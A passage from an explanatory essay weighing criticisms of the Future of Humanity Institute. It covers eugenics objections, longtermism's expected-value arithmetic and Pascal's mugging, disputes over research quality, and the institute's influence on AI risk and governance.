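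Defenders can answer that eugenics, as governments practised it in the last century, meant deciding who was allowed to have children, often through forced sterilisation. FHI's researchers mostly wrote about what adults might choose for themselves or their own children. This difference is important, but it doesn't remove the worry that many private choices could put pressure on everyone else, or lead people to think less of those who are not enhanced.

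Longtermism itself gives great weight to people who will live in the distant future, but it does not rank some people above others. Its main problem is that someone who took its arithmetic literally could use it to excuse almost any harm in the present. If 10,000 trillion people might live in the future, then on a simple count, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth as much as saving 10 billion lives, which is more than everyone now alive.

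FHI's researchers knew about this problem. Sandberg writes of longtermism's "often troubling implications". Bostrom described a related puzzle in 2009, in which an unarmed mugger persuades a philosopher to hand over his wallet by promising an astronomically large reward. However unlikely the philosopher thinks the mugger is to keep his promise, the mugger can name a reward big enough to outweigh that doubt. Many longtermists accept moral limits that no such calculation can override, but FHI never found an agreed solution to the puzzle.

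A reader can reject longtermism and still have good reason to share FHI's worry about AI risk. If there were a 1 percent chance that AI would kill everyone alive today, the expected loss would be about 80 million lives, without counting anyone in the future.

### The quality of the work

Carla Cremer, the former research scholar who also criticised Bostrom's leadership, told Ough that a good part of FHI's research was of low quality and perhaps harmful to people's understanding of global risk. She objected to sorting dangers into separate categories such as AI, pandemics and climate change. She thought researchers should instead look at the institutions and incentives that raise overall risk.

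Ough illustrates this with factory farming. People who study catastrophic risk have promoted better protective equipment for the next pandemic. But crowded farms make new diseases more likely to pass from animals to people, and they persist because a few companies get the profits while everyone shares the danger. Ough says people at FHI usually reply that such upstream causes are worth studying, but that a small institute is unlikely to get quick results by tackling them.

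The reply is reasonable for farming, but AI is a harder case because the upstream causes include competition between companies. FHI did study such causes, in the race model and later in its governance program, so Cremer's criticism fits some of its work better than the rest. Baum took a kinder view of the quality of FHI's work, comparing it favourably with that of famous commentators such as Stephen Hawking and Steven Pinker, who had written about humanity's fate without studying it in much depth.

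Ough concludes in his 2025 book that without FHI, the world would still have invented AI governance and eventually asked whether AI systems could suffer, but it would have had fewer trained people and recognized the dangers of AI later. This is a guess, since he had no history without FHI for comparison, but it fits the record better than the larger claims. Yudkowsky and Omohundro had worked out most of the two theses before FHI published them, and companies were already racing before *Superintelligence* appeared. FHI's contribution was to make these subjects respectable some years earlier, which was very valuable if people used the extra years well.
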